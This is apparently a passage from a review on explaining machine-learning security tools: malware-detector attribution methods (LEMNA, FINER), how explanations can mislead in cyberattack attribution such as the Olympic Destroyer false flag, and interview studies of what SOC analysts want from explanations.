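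But players who didn't open a section might still have considered its contents if someone had pointed them out. They paid for each section and chose from a menu in a fixed order. An expert who learned that a supposed calculator had a second program hidden among its icons might find that very persuasive. Aonzo and colleagues expected analysts to benefit if models showed which static parts of a file mattered. No player saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' evidence would have helped, distracted or misled them.

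The ranks are also global, so SHAP might rank the network section first for a single file with unusual traffic. They depend on how the researchers encoded the data, too. At least one behavioural section was missing from 83% of the training reports, while sections about the file itself were nearly always present, which may be why the models relied on the file sections.

The models could also miss evidence that was easy for a person to interpret. Both failed on an adware program that contacted a malicious web domain. Every expert who classified it correctly had opened the network section, and the rules allowed players to look the domain up online. The domain's reputation wasn't among the models' features, so a SHAP explanation couldn't have included it.

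In a further test, Aonzo and colleagues retrained both models on the sections that experts used most. They then replayed rounds from the five best experts, giving the models only what each expert had opened. With five sections, the random forest classified four of eight files correctly and the neural network three. With seven, each model classified five of 13 correctly. The experts had classified all of these files correctly. Aonzo and colleagues describe the models as worse than random guessing, but four of eight matches chance, and all the samples are very small.

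On the full collection of reports, the random forest trained on the experts' seven favourite sections ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one 95% of the time, and the neural network 97%. With all 13 sections, both figures were above 99%. A designer could therefore build a detector on evidence that analysts already use, with some loss of accuracy, instead of trying to explain one that relies on other evidence.

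### LEMNA and neighbouring features

Explanation methods borrowed from other fields have a further problem with code, where a feature often means little on its own. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a neural network that finds where functions begin in raw machine code. In one example, four bytes with the value 90 come just before the start of a function. Each stands for an instruction that does nothing, and compilers insert runs of them as padding. These bytes are a good clue that a function is about to start only when they appear together.

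LIME's single linear model treats the features as independent. LEMNA also learns from altered copies of the input, but it fits a mixture of $K$ linear models to them:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\beta_k x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \sum_{j=2}^{M}\lvert\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}\rvert\le S.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of linear model $k$, $\epsilon_k$ is its error, and $\beta_{kj}$ is the coefficient it gives to feature $j$ of $M$. Using several linear models lets LEMNA follow a curved boundary between the classes. The constraint on the right, known as fused lasso, limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features. If $S$ is small, a run of padding bytes gets similar coefficients and stands out as a group. LEMNA then takes the linear model that fits best near the input and reports the features with the largest coefficients.

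Guo and colleagues also applied LEMNA to a detector of malicious PDF files with 135 features. Neighbouring features are fairly independent of each other, so they raised $S$ from 0.0001 to 10,000, which almost entirely removes the constraint. LEMNA's advantage on the malware task therefore had to come mainly from the mixture of models. Its average error in reproducing the detector's output was 0.026, compared with 0.118 for LIME. When they copied the values of the five features LEMNA ranked most important from one file into a file of the opposite class, the detector changed its classification in 75% of cases, whereas LIME's choices did no better than random ones.

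This advantage didn't carry over to every detector. He and colleagues later compared the methods by how far a detector's score fell when they masked the parts each method ranked highest. LEMNA did worse than LIME on an Android malware detector (a fall of 0.092 against 0.119) and on a detector of vulnerable source code (0.248 against 0.345), and was only slightly ahead on a Windows malware detector. The source-code detector is a recurrent network, the type LEMNA was meant for. He and colleagues used their own implementation and a different measure, so their results don't refute the original ones, but they mean a designer has to test fidelity again for each detector.

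Guo and colleagues used LEMNA more directly, to repair models. They identified the features behind each error, added training examples with those features randomised, and retrained the PDF detector. In a test set of 3,000 files, missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false positives fell from 13 to 5.

### FINER and readable units of code

Grouping neighbouring features still leaves an analyst with fragments. He and colleagues show this with an Android detector that takes an app as a sequence of opcodes, the elementary instructions of compiled code. The detector classified one app, with 28,245 opcodes, as malware with 100% confidence. The ten opcodes that LIME ranked as most important were scattered through the code and did not show what the app did.

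FINER moves the explanation from opcodes to whole functions, which are closer to the units that Votipka and colleagues saw people choose between. It works in four steps:

1. A security expert defines the unit. For malware, an existing tool divides the program into functions.
2. FINER passes each function through the detector's own feature extraction and finds where the result sits in the model's input. This produces a map from input positions to functions.
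3. Several attribution methods score the functions. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, now replace whole functions with material from benign programs. Methods that use the network's gradients still score individual features, and FINER adds up the absolute scores within each function.
4. FINER checks how well each method's ranking accounts for the score of this particular file, gives more weight to the better ones, and shows the analyst the top $k$ functions in the combined ranking.

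Adding absolute scores ignores whether each opcode pushed the model's output towards "malicious" or away from it. Suppose one function contains opcodes scored +0.02, +0.05 and −0.03, and another contains a single opcode scored +0.06. The first gets 0.10 and ranks higher, although its net score is only +0.04. For the gradient methods, a high rank therefore means that a function had a lot of influence, not necessarily that it pushed the output towards "malicious".

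The fidelity score follows the same units. He and colleagues call it model prediction drop:

$$\mathrm{MPD}_k=f(x)-f(x'_k),$$

where $f(x)$ is the detector's malware score for the program and $x'_k$ is the program with its $k$ highest-ranked functions replaced. If replacing 25 functions lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the drop is 0.15. The test used by Warnecke and colleagues usually set individual features to zero. FINER substitutes benign material, which should leave the input looking more like a real program, and ties $k$ to the number of functions an analyst is prepared to read.

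At $k=25$, the full version of FINER produced drops of 0.18 on the Android detector and 0.21 on the Windows one. A drop of 0.5 required replacing about 1,000 functions in the Android apps and 350 in the Windows programs. The short list an analyst could read therefore accounts for a fairly small part of a typical score.

FINER also retrains the detector to make it easier to explain. It replaces the highest-attribution regions of a malware sample and trains the detector to classify the result as benign. Accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.4% for Android and from 88.8% to 90.4% for Windows. But model prediction drop measures how far the score falls after almost the same replacement, so the retraining partly trains the detector to do well on this metric. A larger drop after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the detector has learned to recognise malicious code.

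### Fidelity tests and the analyst's work

Computed tests like these can reject an explanation that names parts the model hardly used, but they can't show how much work an explanation saves. He et al. say that FINER cuts the security expert's workload by at least 37.1%, but they based that figure on how many functions had to be replaced to lower the Android detector's score by 0.1, which was 22 with FINER and 35 without it. They didn't time any analysts, and an analyst's job isn't finished when the score has fallen by 0.1.

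Comparing explanations with human labels comes closer to the task. Experts had marked the malicious functions in 13 files from three pieces of malware, and He and colleagues checked whether FINER ranked those functions highly. In a password-stealing file from the Pegasus malware, the two functions FINER ranked highest contained the main code for decrypting and extracting passwords. In a Carbanak file, only six of 804 functions were malicious, and FINER placed a malicious function above a benign one 84% of the time, which still leaves about 130 benign functions ranked above the average malicious one. This comparison does not test fidelity, because a faithful explanation of a detector that relies on artefacts would score badly against the experts' labels.

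He and colleagues also consulted five malware analysts, who all thought highlighted functions would be more useful than highlighted opcodes. The analysts then read disassembled samples, spending around 26 minutes on each, and chose between FINER's explanation and one from DeepReflect, an earlier tool. They picked FINER's every time, rated it four out of five on average, and in some cases estimated it could save more than 70% of the manual effort. However, they chose after reading the code, so they were judging how well each explanation matched what they already knew. To test whether an explanation helps analysts reach the answer sooner or misleads them, a trial has to show them the explanation first, as the live trial with flagged PDFs and macros did.

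Such a trial would also need files that are as hard to analyze as real ones. FINER assumes that other tools have already undone packing, the compression or encryption that hides a program's code, but seven of the analysts in Yong Wong and colleagues' interviews named unpacking as one of their time-consuming tasks. The five analysts asked to see how data and control pass between the highlighted functions, which neither a ranking nor a language model's separate description of each function would show. For example, a function that reads passwords and another that opens a network connection may each look harmless, but if the first passes its output to the second, the program may be stealing passwords.

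## What attributing an attack requires of an explanation

Suppose the program on the finance laptop steals passwords and sends them to an outside server. The company can remove it without knowing whose it is. The company's security staff may still ask whether the same people attacked other companies this month, which group they belong to and who they work for. These are all questions of attribution, but the answers inform different decisions.

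### Campaign, group and responsible party

The narrowest attribution claim is that several incidents belong to one campaign, a coordinated series of attacks with a common aim. An incident responder can use this immediately by searching the company's logs for servers seen at other victims. A broader claim is that the same group ran several campaigns. Threat-intelligence teams, who study attackers, use it to decide which attack methods to prepare for. The broadest claim is that a particular state or organisation was responsible, and governments use it when they consider sanctions or criminal charges. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argues that the decision-maker's goals determine which kind of attribution matters, and that ultimate responsibility is also a legal and political question.

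The best evidence on how practitioners use these answers comes from *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, by Saha, Mattei and colleagues. In interviews of about an hour each, they asked 15 practitioners with more than five years' experience about advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled and often state-backed attackers who pick their targets and may stay in a network for months. Two researchers coded the transcripts and reached high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8).

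The practitioners usually asked first whether an attack was targeted. If it was, they worked out the attacker's methods and only sometimes went on to name a country. Seven said that victims care first about the scope of the incident, and one said the culprit's identity comes "right at the end, if at all". But identity can matter early. Another participant imagined defending a Ukrainian network, where Russian intruders would probably go straight for the server that controls accounts and then wipe everything, while Chinese intruders might stay longer. A responder facing both would want to stop the Russians first, and a quick, tentative attribution would help with that more than a firm one a month later.

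Saha and colleagues don't treat their counts as frequencies, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics and most participants came from the US and Europe.

### Time and standard of proof

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its rules for attribution. Its analysts can group as few as two related events into an "activity cluster", such as two banks receiving the same malicious file, without knowing who sent it. They normally watch the activity for at least six months before treating it as the work of a single unnamed group. They name the group only when they have strong evidence from several reliable sources. An analyst doing triage, by contrast, must decide quickly about each alert and can escalate it if the evidence is unclear.

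Attribution requires stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If a responder searches the logs for the wrong group's servers, the company loses a few hours. Publicly accusing the wrong country can cause a diplomatic dispute, and Unit 42 adds that it can lead other defenders to prioritise the wrong security measures. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The evidence tends to get weaker as the claim gets broader. Rid and Buchanan (2014) point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer the motive by testing hypotheses. They also describe how technical detail drops out as findings pass from investigators to political leaders. Those leaders still need to know how much of the conclusion rests on judgement, even if they don't need details such as file hashes.

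### Shared tools and copied attacks

Suppose a model attributes the password stealer to group A, and a feature attribution ranks an encryption routine, a server address and the attackers' working hours as the main reasons. The ranking could be perfectly faithful to the model without showing whether other groups share those traits.

Saha and colleagues' participants gave several reasons why technical evidence might not identify the group behind an attack. One described a company that developed malware for about ten Chinese groups, so the code pointed to China but not to any one group. Another had seen signs of one group using another group's servers. A third said that some groups sell an attack to ordinary criminals once they have finished with it. Four mentioned attackers who rely on tools already installed on the victim's machines, which leaves analysts little distinctive code to compare.

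Researchers can rarely measure how often this misleads a model, because they don't know for certain who carried out real attacks. Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* by using records from a 2013 hacking contest in which 20 teams attacked one another's computers. They trained models on the first 90% of the attacks against each team, then used them to identify the attackers in the rest. The best model, a random forest, was right 37% of the time on average, compared with about 5% for guessing.

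Most of the classifier's errors involved teams reusing an attack that another team had launched first. Such copies made up almost 90% of all attacks. Training only on the originator's attacks lowered accuracy to 34%, so the copies carried information about who was copying. Keeping the attacks of the three teams that used each one most often raised accuracy to 42%. Nunes and colleagues call this copying deception, but a team may have reused an attack simply because it worked, so the contest is better evidence about borrowing than about deliberate framing.

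### The false flags in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website reportedly went down, so people couldn't print their tickets. Researchers soon found similarities to several known groups, and Cisco's threat-research team, Talos, described these similarities later that month.

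The malware Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and the Lazarus group, which the US links to North Korea, had used a file called evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank. Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus's malware also both erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. But security researchers had already published these details, so anyone could have copied them. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was itself based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. Its function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. Other features resembled NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and didn't identify a culprit.

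The most persuasive clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus was a Rich header, a record of the tools used to build a Windows program that Microsoft's software adds to the file. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one from Lazarus malware, and SecurityWeek reported that it matched no other file in the database of the security company Kaspersky. An explanation that ranked this header as the strongest evidence would therefore have looked excellent.

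Kaspersky's researchers describe on the company's blog, Securelist, how they checked the header against the program's code. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old set of programming tools, but the code referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when those tools came out, and the program's startup code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program. They seem to have forgotten to do this in another version, apparently built shortly after the attack, which had a genuine header.

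Other evidence suggested that Lazarus was not responsible. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) noted that malware in earlier North Korean attacks had been protected by passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password in this attack was "123". Kaspersky's accounts differ on how much the header misled its staff. According to *The Olympic False Flag*, the staff preliminarily concluded from the header that Lazarus was responsible, but looked again after finding inconsistencies at a victim's site. The blog says they were suspicious of the header from the start.

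Exposing the forgery removed one argument for blaming Lazarus but didn't identify the attackers. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the UK government blamed a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said it had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers (*UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020). That month, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment against six members of the unit (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The UK had already held the same unit responsible for NotPetya, so one of the weak similarities had suggested the right attackers.

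### Weighing a clue against rival groups

Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, uses Olympic Destroyer to show that analysts can measure code similarity exactly and still need expertise to interpret it. A figure such as 18.5% describes the overlap with one group's code. To decide between groups, an analyst must also know how likely the same overlap would be if another group were responsible.

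Suppose that either group A or group B put the password stealer on the laptop, and that the two were equally likely to have done it before anyone examined the evidence. The attackers got in through a fake invoice, which is how 90% of A's attacks and 80% of B's begin. Although the invoice fits A's habits very well, it raises the chance that A did it only from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.80), or 53%.

The program also contains an encryption routine found in 60% of A's attacks but only 3% of B's. If the two traits occur independently within each group's attacks, the odds become

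$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{evidence})}{P(B\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{0.90}{0.80}\times\frac{0.60}{0.03}=22.5,$$

which is a 96% chance that A was responsible. The routine is less typical of A than the invoice is, but it separates the two groups far better.

Now suppose B has read a public report on A's routine and plants it to frame A, so it appears in 30% of B's attacks. The odds that A was responsible fall to 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance. Because the file itself is unchanged, a model trained before B began copying would still attribute it to A with great confidence, and a faithful explanation would still rank the routine first.

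Counting the same evidence twice can also mislead an analyst. If the routine always comes in a toolkit with a particular error message, the message adds no information once the routine has been found. An analyst who multiplied by 0.60/0.03 again for the message would arrive at 99.8%.

### What the explanation has to contain

An analyst first needs to know where each piece of evidence came from. Unit 42 grades the reliability of each source from A to F and the credibility of the information separately, from 1 to 6. Its own monitoring data starts at A, but analysts lower the grade if an intruder may have tampered with the logs. The explanation should also show whether several clues come from one shared tool, and whether a trait used as evidence was public before the attack, since that determines who could have copied it.

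The explanation should show how common each important clue is among rival groups as well as for the suspect. Reliable percentages will often be unavailable, but even "we have seen this in two other groups" is more useful than a high importance score.

The explanation also has to include the evidence against the conclusion. For Olympic Destroyer, that meant the short password and the mismatch between the header and the code. A feature attribution can show features that lowered a model's score, but not a contradiction the model never checked for. In TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts test a conclusion against alternative explanations. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) proposes doing this in formal logic, with software that weighs arguments for and against each suspect, because machine-learning models perform poorly when similar evidence points to several attackers.

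Finally, the analyst needs to know how confident to be. In the invented case, the 69% depends on a guess about how often B plants the routine. If the true rate is 10%, the chance that A was responsible is 87%, and if it is 60%, the chance is 53%. The explanation should include that range and the assumption behind it. The UK government said the GRU was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible and reported high confidence in that assessment. But Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official attributions mention evidence or probability. Secrecy is one likely reason, since Talos notes that agencies with intercepted messages or human sources may be the least willing to share them.

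An explanation should enable a threat-intelligence analyst to identify the clue that matters most, say which other groups could have produced it, and estimate how the conclusion would change if the clue were forged. Researchers could test whether analysts can do this after reading the explanation.

### Models that attribute attacks

Many attribution models have to choose from a fixed list of groups, so they attribute malware from a new group to a known one. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, built a system that can abstain. It applies separate classifiers for each known group in order of reliability, and abstains if none finds enough evidence. In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups missing from the training data, and the system abstained on 94% of those samples. Its precision on samples from known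 groups was 92%.

At most about 71% of the system's attributions in that test would be right, not 92%. Of 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unknown groups, and the system would wrongly attribute about 52 of them. Even if it correctly attributed all the other 130, only 130 of its 182 attributions would be right. So an explanation has to include how often the system names a group when the real attacker isn't on its list.

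The system's inputs also make it hard to explain. It converts the text strings in a program into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. SHAP could rank those numbers, but an analyst would need the original strings to check whether another group uses the same ones.

Language models can write out their reasons for an attribution. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that retrieve threat intelligence, attribute an attack to a group or nation, and justify the answer in prose. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) gave classifiers and ChatGPT evidence from a 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government. They conclude that AI can solve attribution with proper fine-tuning. A single case is weak support for such a broad claim, especially since they had already established the culprit from published reports.

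A written justification is also hard to score. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a task in which a model summarises the evidence that best supports a conclusion. The paper scores these summaries with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a summary shares with a reference answer. A summary identical to the reference answer except that it named the wrong group would score very well.

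Security staff surveyed in *Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025) expressed high interest in attribution as part of an alert's explanation. Saha and colleagues recommend that tools focus on attackers' methods and give an interpretable summary of the attack, but they didn't test one. No study appears to have measured whether an explanation changes an analyst's attribution. Such a study could reasonably start with the hacking-contest records, since the culprits are known. Some of the cases would need a forged clue like the Rich header, because an explanation that helps analysts with genuine evidence could also make a false flag more convincing.

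## How interviews and surveys elicit explanation requirements

The requirements proposed so far come mostly from analyzing what each task involves. Researchers can also ask practitioners what they need, a process software engineers call requirements elicitation. The answers depend a good deal on whom the researchers ask and how they word the questions.

### Screening, interviewing and coding

Mink and colleagues began with a short screening survey about people's jobs, industries and years in security. Participants needed at least a year of industry experience designing, managing or using tools that classify things as malicious or benign, whether the tools used machine learning or hand-written rules. The researchers excluded people in the European Economic Area and mainland China because of privacy laws.

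Recruitment ran from November 2021 to September 2022. The researchers advertised on social media and in security forums, but 17 of the 18 participants came through personal contacts or Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. All 18 were men. Seven worked as managers and only two as security analysts, although 16 said they used security tools. With only two analysts, a need shared by half of all analysts would have a one-in-four chance of going unmentioned, even if each analyst mentioned every need they had.

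The interviews averaged 63 minutes and covered participants' work, their tools and their views of machine learning before turning to explanations. Mink and colleagues then asked participants to imagine that their usual tool had unexpectedly flagged something as malicious, and to say what they would do and whether that would change if the tool used machine learning. The interviewer then described four kinds of extra information: the object's history, a confidence score, similar examples, and the features that most influenced the prediction. Participants said whether each would help, how they would use it, what they would ideally add and what worried them.

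The order of these questions can change the answers. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared two orders at a German IT company whose staff used personnel management software. Nine interviewees saw a list of types of explanation at the start and named an average of 11.7 distinct needs each. Another nine answered freely before seeing the list and named an average of 14.8, though their interviews lasted about four minutes longer, which may account for some of the difference. Mink and colleagues' guide also puts an open question about useful information before the four examples, but marks it as optional, so some participants may have heard the researchers' ideas before being asked for their own.

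The wording of the questions also made it easy to agree. For each example, the guide asks something close to "would you find that helpful?" Klünder warns of a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to an explanation because they see no downside to having one. People may also misjudge what they would want in a situation they are only imagining, a problem known as hypothetical bias.

Two researchers then coded the transcripts, which means labelling what participants said by topic. They coded three interviews together to build a list of codes and the other 15 separately, comparing their work after every four. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

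$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the code. Suppose they check 15 interviews for worries about information overload. One finds it in eight interviews and the other in seven, and they disagree about only one interview. Then $p_o$ is 0.93, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.87. With two disagreements, kappa would fall to about 0.73.

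Mink and colleagues required a kappa, which measures agreement between coders, above 0.8 for each code. When a code fell short, the coders discussed their disagreements, revised the list of codes and updated their coding of the earlier interviews. Two codes still fell short, so a third researcher recoded the first four interviews, after which agreement was high. A high kappa means the coders understood the transcripts in the same way, but it isn't evidence that participants would act as they said they would.

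The researchers stopped recruiting when interviews no longer produced new ideas, a point known as saturation. They judged this by participants' overall views of machine learning, not by what participants wanted explained. Several requests for explanations came from only one person each, so a 19th interview could easily have added a new one.

### What practitioners wanted and feared

Most participants welcomed all four examples, although few had seen them before. Mink and colleagues give one combined figure for how many would use highlighted features or object history to understand an event.

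| Explanation | Had encountered it | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highlighted features | 3 | 15 | 7 | 5, including history |
| Object history | 4 | 16 | 2 | 5, including features |
| Similar examples | 3 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence score | 7 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The difference between 14 and 16 out of 18 is too small to rank the explanations. Even if the participants had been a random sample, 16 would be compatible with about 65% to 99% of practitioners approving, and 14 with about 52% to 94%. Twelve participants also described at least one explanation as unhelpful in some or all cases, and only seven said that explanations would make them more likely to adopt a machine-learning tool. The interviewer also asked participants to choose the most useful of the four explanations, but the paper reports no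 counts for that question.

Ten participants wanted to use an explanation to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to use it to understand the security event, though the paper's list of codes swaps these two figures. Nobody linked confidence scores to understanding the event. One manager would use a score to set policy, with an analyst investigating anything below 70% by hand, but a researcher said that seeing 72% confidence in a security decision made them nervous.

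Participants who liked similar examples wanted limits on which ones were shown. One manager asked for examples from the last 90 to 120 days, because attacks in the same campaign tend to look alike. A developer wanted them to come from the organisation's own environment, because examples from everywhere had confused people. A security engineer would also use similar examples to reopen old cases. If the model flags a packet now but did not flag an identical one two weeks ago, either the model has changed or the earlier packet was an unnoticed attack.

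Other requests went beyond the single alert. A developer wanted a timeline of events that also showed the affected users. The engineer wanted to see how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. This would save time but could spread a bad habit if those colleagues routinely ignored an important type of alert. A researcher wanted to know what had changed each time the model was retrained, which suits the people who maintain models better than the analysts who use them.

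Participants worried that explanations would overload analysts or add to their work. An engineer feared that a wrong explanation could persuade someone that a real attack was a false positive. It is hard to tell how common this fear was, because interviewers were supposed to ask participants who hadn't raised the subject whether a false explanation could be misleading. One analyst wanted tools to show a warning that they could be wrong and any inconsistencies in the evidence.

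Managers disagreed about whether a tool should suggest what to do. One with 25 years' experience said most people want information they can act on immediately, such as which addresses and ports to block, but added that recommending actions is riskier than explaining. Another saw little need for suggestions because their SOC had playbooks, sets of predefined responses that its leadership regularly reviewed, and a tool's advice might contradict them. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the explanation supplies facts that a playbook can't list in advance, such as the attackers' addresses to block.

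### Turning a quotation into a requirement

The manager's first question was "What are the IPs I need to block?" It names a piece of information, but a designer couldn't yet test a tool against it. Suppose the password stealer on the finance laptop contacted 12 outside addresses. Two belong to the attackers and ten to legitimate services, including the company's backup supplier. A testable requirement might look like this:

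| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| User | The tier-2 analyst responsible for containing the attack |
| Decision | Which of the 12 addresses to block at the firewall now |
| Information needed | How each address is linked to the malware, what else in the company uses it, and what the playbook permits |
| Time limit | Five minutes from opening the escalated alert |
| Acceptable error | Miss no more than 1 in 20 attacker addresses, and block no more than 1 in 50 legitimate addresses that the business depends on |
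| Test | Past incidents with known answers, handled with and without the explanation |

Only some of this comes from the manager, who was speaking about what most people want, so the researcher would have to confirm the user and the decision with analysts who block addresses. The analyst also needs evidence for each address, not just a list, because another manager in the study didn't know anyone who reacted to an alert without investigating it.

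The acceptable error depends on what each mistake costs. If an address belongs to the attackers with probability $p$, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_b$, where $C_b$ is the cost of blocking a legitimate address. Leaving it open has an expected cost of $pC_m$, where $C_m$ is the cost of missing an attacker. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

$$p>\frac{C_b}{C_b+C_m}.$$

If a missed attacker costs $19,000 and wrongly blocking the backup supplier for an afternoon costs $1,000, the analyst should block the supplier's address once the chance that it belongs to the attackers passes 5%. If the address also handles the company's payroll and a wrong block costs $19,000, the threshold is 50%, so the explanation has to show what else uses the address. The time limit should come from the company's own incidents, particularly how quickly attackers got data out.

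The test has to include cases where the explanation wrongly flags a legitimate service, and some where there is nothing to block. Otherwise, an analyst who blocked every address on the list might pass. The test also needs enough decisions, because if analysts make no wrong blocks in $n$ decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 50 therefore takes at least 150 decisions about important legitimate addresses without a mistake, for example 15 by each of ten analysts. It would take more decisions if analysts all tended to make mistakes on the same address.

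### Analyst tiers and the CORTEX design

Rastogi and colleagues studied a larger group for *Too Much to Trust?*. They collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 SOC staff, nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3. They report the total interview time as both "over 810" minutes and 761 minutes. These totals average about 34 and 32 minutes per person, about half the length of Mink and colleagues' interviews.

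The survey responses warrant some caution. In the earlier *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi and colleagues received 236 responses to a similar questionnaire and found that generative AI had written some of the answers. Three graduate researchers kept only the responses they judged to be human-written, but the paper doesn't report how many they kept. The methods section of *Too Much to Trust?* describes no such check, so it is unclear how many of its 248 responses represent an analyst's own views.

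In the interviews, tier-1 analysts favoured a short summary, any matches with known malicious addresses or files, and a next step. Tier-2 analysts wanted to see how alerts on different systems formed stages of one attack. Tier-3 analysts wanted to know more about the model, including its uncertainty and how its behaviour changed over time, but only four people represented this tier. The tiers' needs also overlapped. For example, a SOC manager whom the researchers count as tier 3 wanted to know how a model had arrived at a confidence score of 92%, including which past incidents supported it, so the request was partly for event context.

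Explanation needs also varied with experience and access to data. Several participants with more than three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step instructions but thought they might help newcomers. Another participant pointed out that people in different roles can see different data, so an explanation could depend on a record its reader isn't allowed to open.

The group's survey respondents and interviewees also seemed to have different priorities. Respondents in *Survey Perspective* valued feature contributions and preferred charts to long text. Interviewees rarely said they would use detailed feature graphs on a live alert, and one called the graphics just "OK". Klünder likewise found little overlap between methods. The 188 people who took the personnel-software survey named 364 distinct needs, and the nine interviewees who saw the list late named 133, but only 25 needs appeared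 in both sets. Researchers who use only one method may therefore miss many needs that another would find.

Rastogi and colleagues report that analysts would accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time almost 60% of the time. This ignores what happens in the other 40% of cases. If correct information saves three minutes and wrong information costs five, the average result is

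$$0.6\times 3-0.4\times 5=-0.2\text{ minutes},$$

a small loss on every alert, even before counting any real attack that the analyst closes by mistake. A willingness to accept less accurate output could be an early sign of overreliance.

Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, an interface that serves all three tiers by starting with a short explanation and adding detail on request. For a suspicious outgoing connection, a tier-1 analyst would see one sentence saying that the machine had contacted a known malicious address, with advice to isolate the machine and escalate. A tier-2 analyst could open a timeline connecting the alert to earlier failed logins, and a tier-3 analyst could add feature attributions.

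CORTEX would also record which panels each analyst opened and adjust what it showed by default. This could hide evidence that analysts don't know they need. For example, the experts in Aonzo and colleagues' malware game rarely opened the resources section, so an interface that learned from them would have hidden it even when it contained signs of malware.

One of the paper's own examples shows how a fluent explanation can mislead a new analyst, who might well find it more convincing than the log it describes. The log shows a failed login for the user "admin", a switch to the all-powerful root account and then an outgoing connection. The CORTEX version describes an attack that begins with "brute-force access", meaning repeated password guessing, although the log contains only one failed login. It then matches the attack to a Windows command shell technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue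 of attackers' methods, but the log comes from a Unix-type system.

The case for layers of detail rests partly on Rastogi and colleagues' proposed trust–explainability curve, in which trust rises as explanations become more detailed and then falls when there is too much to absorb. Interviewees did complain about excessive detail, but average trust in the published scores keeps rising, from 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers omitted some of the data for lack of space, and they seem to have assigned the scores themselves from what analysts said. The complexity levels are also inconsistent, because praise for a list of immediate actions counts as high complexity for one analyst and medium for another.

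The CORTEX paper provides evidence about analysts' opinions, but whether CORTEX improves triage remains unknown. A box in the paper reports results from a simulated SOC in which people handled ten alerts, taking an average of 3.3 minutes with CORTEX and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations. With CORTEX, reported workload was 18% lower, and people's trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. The box quotes an analyst from a "pilot study", but the methods section describes only the survey and interviews. The paper doesn't give the number of participants in the simulation, a statistical test of the results or a count of correct decisions. Trust that matches the model's confidence may also be misplaced, because a model can be confident and wrong.

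### SHAP and LIME on a network alert

Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC and showed them the output of real explanation methods. Each participant first discussed what makes a good alert, then compared two alerts about a network scan, in which someone probes a machine to see what is running on it. One alert came from a hand-written rule that triggers when the same address makes more than 50 connection attempts in one second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP.

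The explanations consisted of the three highest-scoring features, a table summarising the training data, and some text. For SHAP, the top features were a value in the network packet header (0.18), a limit on how far packets can travel (0.14), and the size of a data buffer (0.09). The table gives a sum of 8.2. If that is the total for all features, these three account for only 5% of it.

Participants found the rule's alert detailed and easy to understand. They thought the machine-learning alert required more knowledge, but SHAP and LIME drew their attention to features they had considered uninteresting. One participant said they would never have thought to check some of these values, and that starting with the most important ones sped up their work. The study can't show whether these features were good evidence of a scan or artefacts of the training data, like those Warnecke and colleagues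 found in other security models.

Eriksson and Grov argue that a detector with more false alerts might sometimes be the better choice if its alerts are easier to analyse. This could save time overall, since an SOC would need about 67 hours for 1,000 alerts at four minutes each but only 50 hours for 1,500 alerts at two minutes each. However, participants as a group saw no advantage in analysis time for either type of alert, and the researchers didn't time them.

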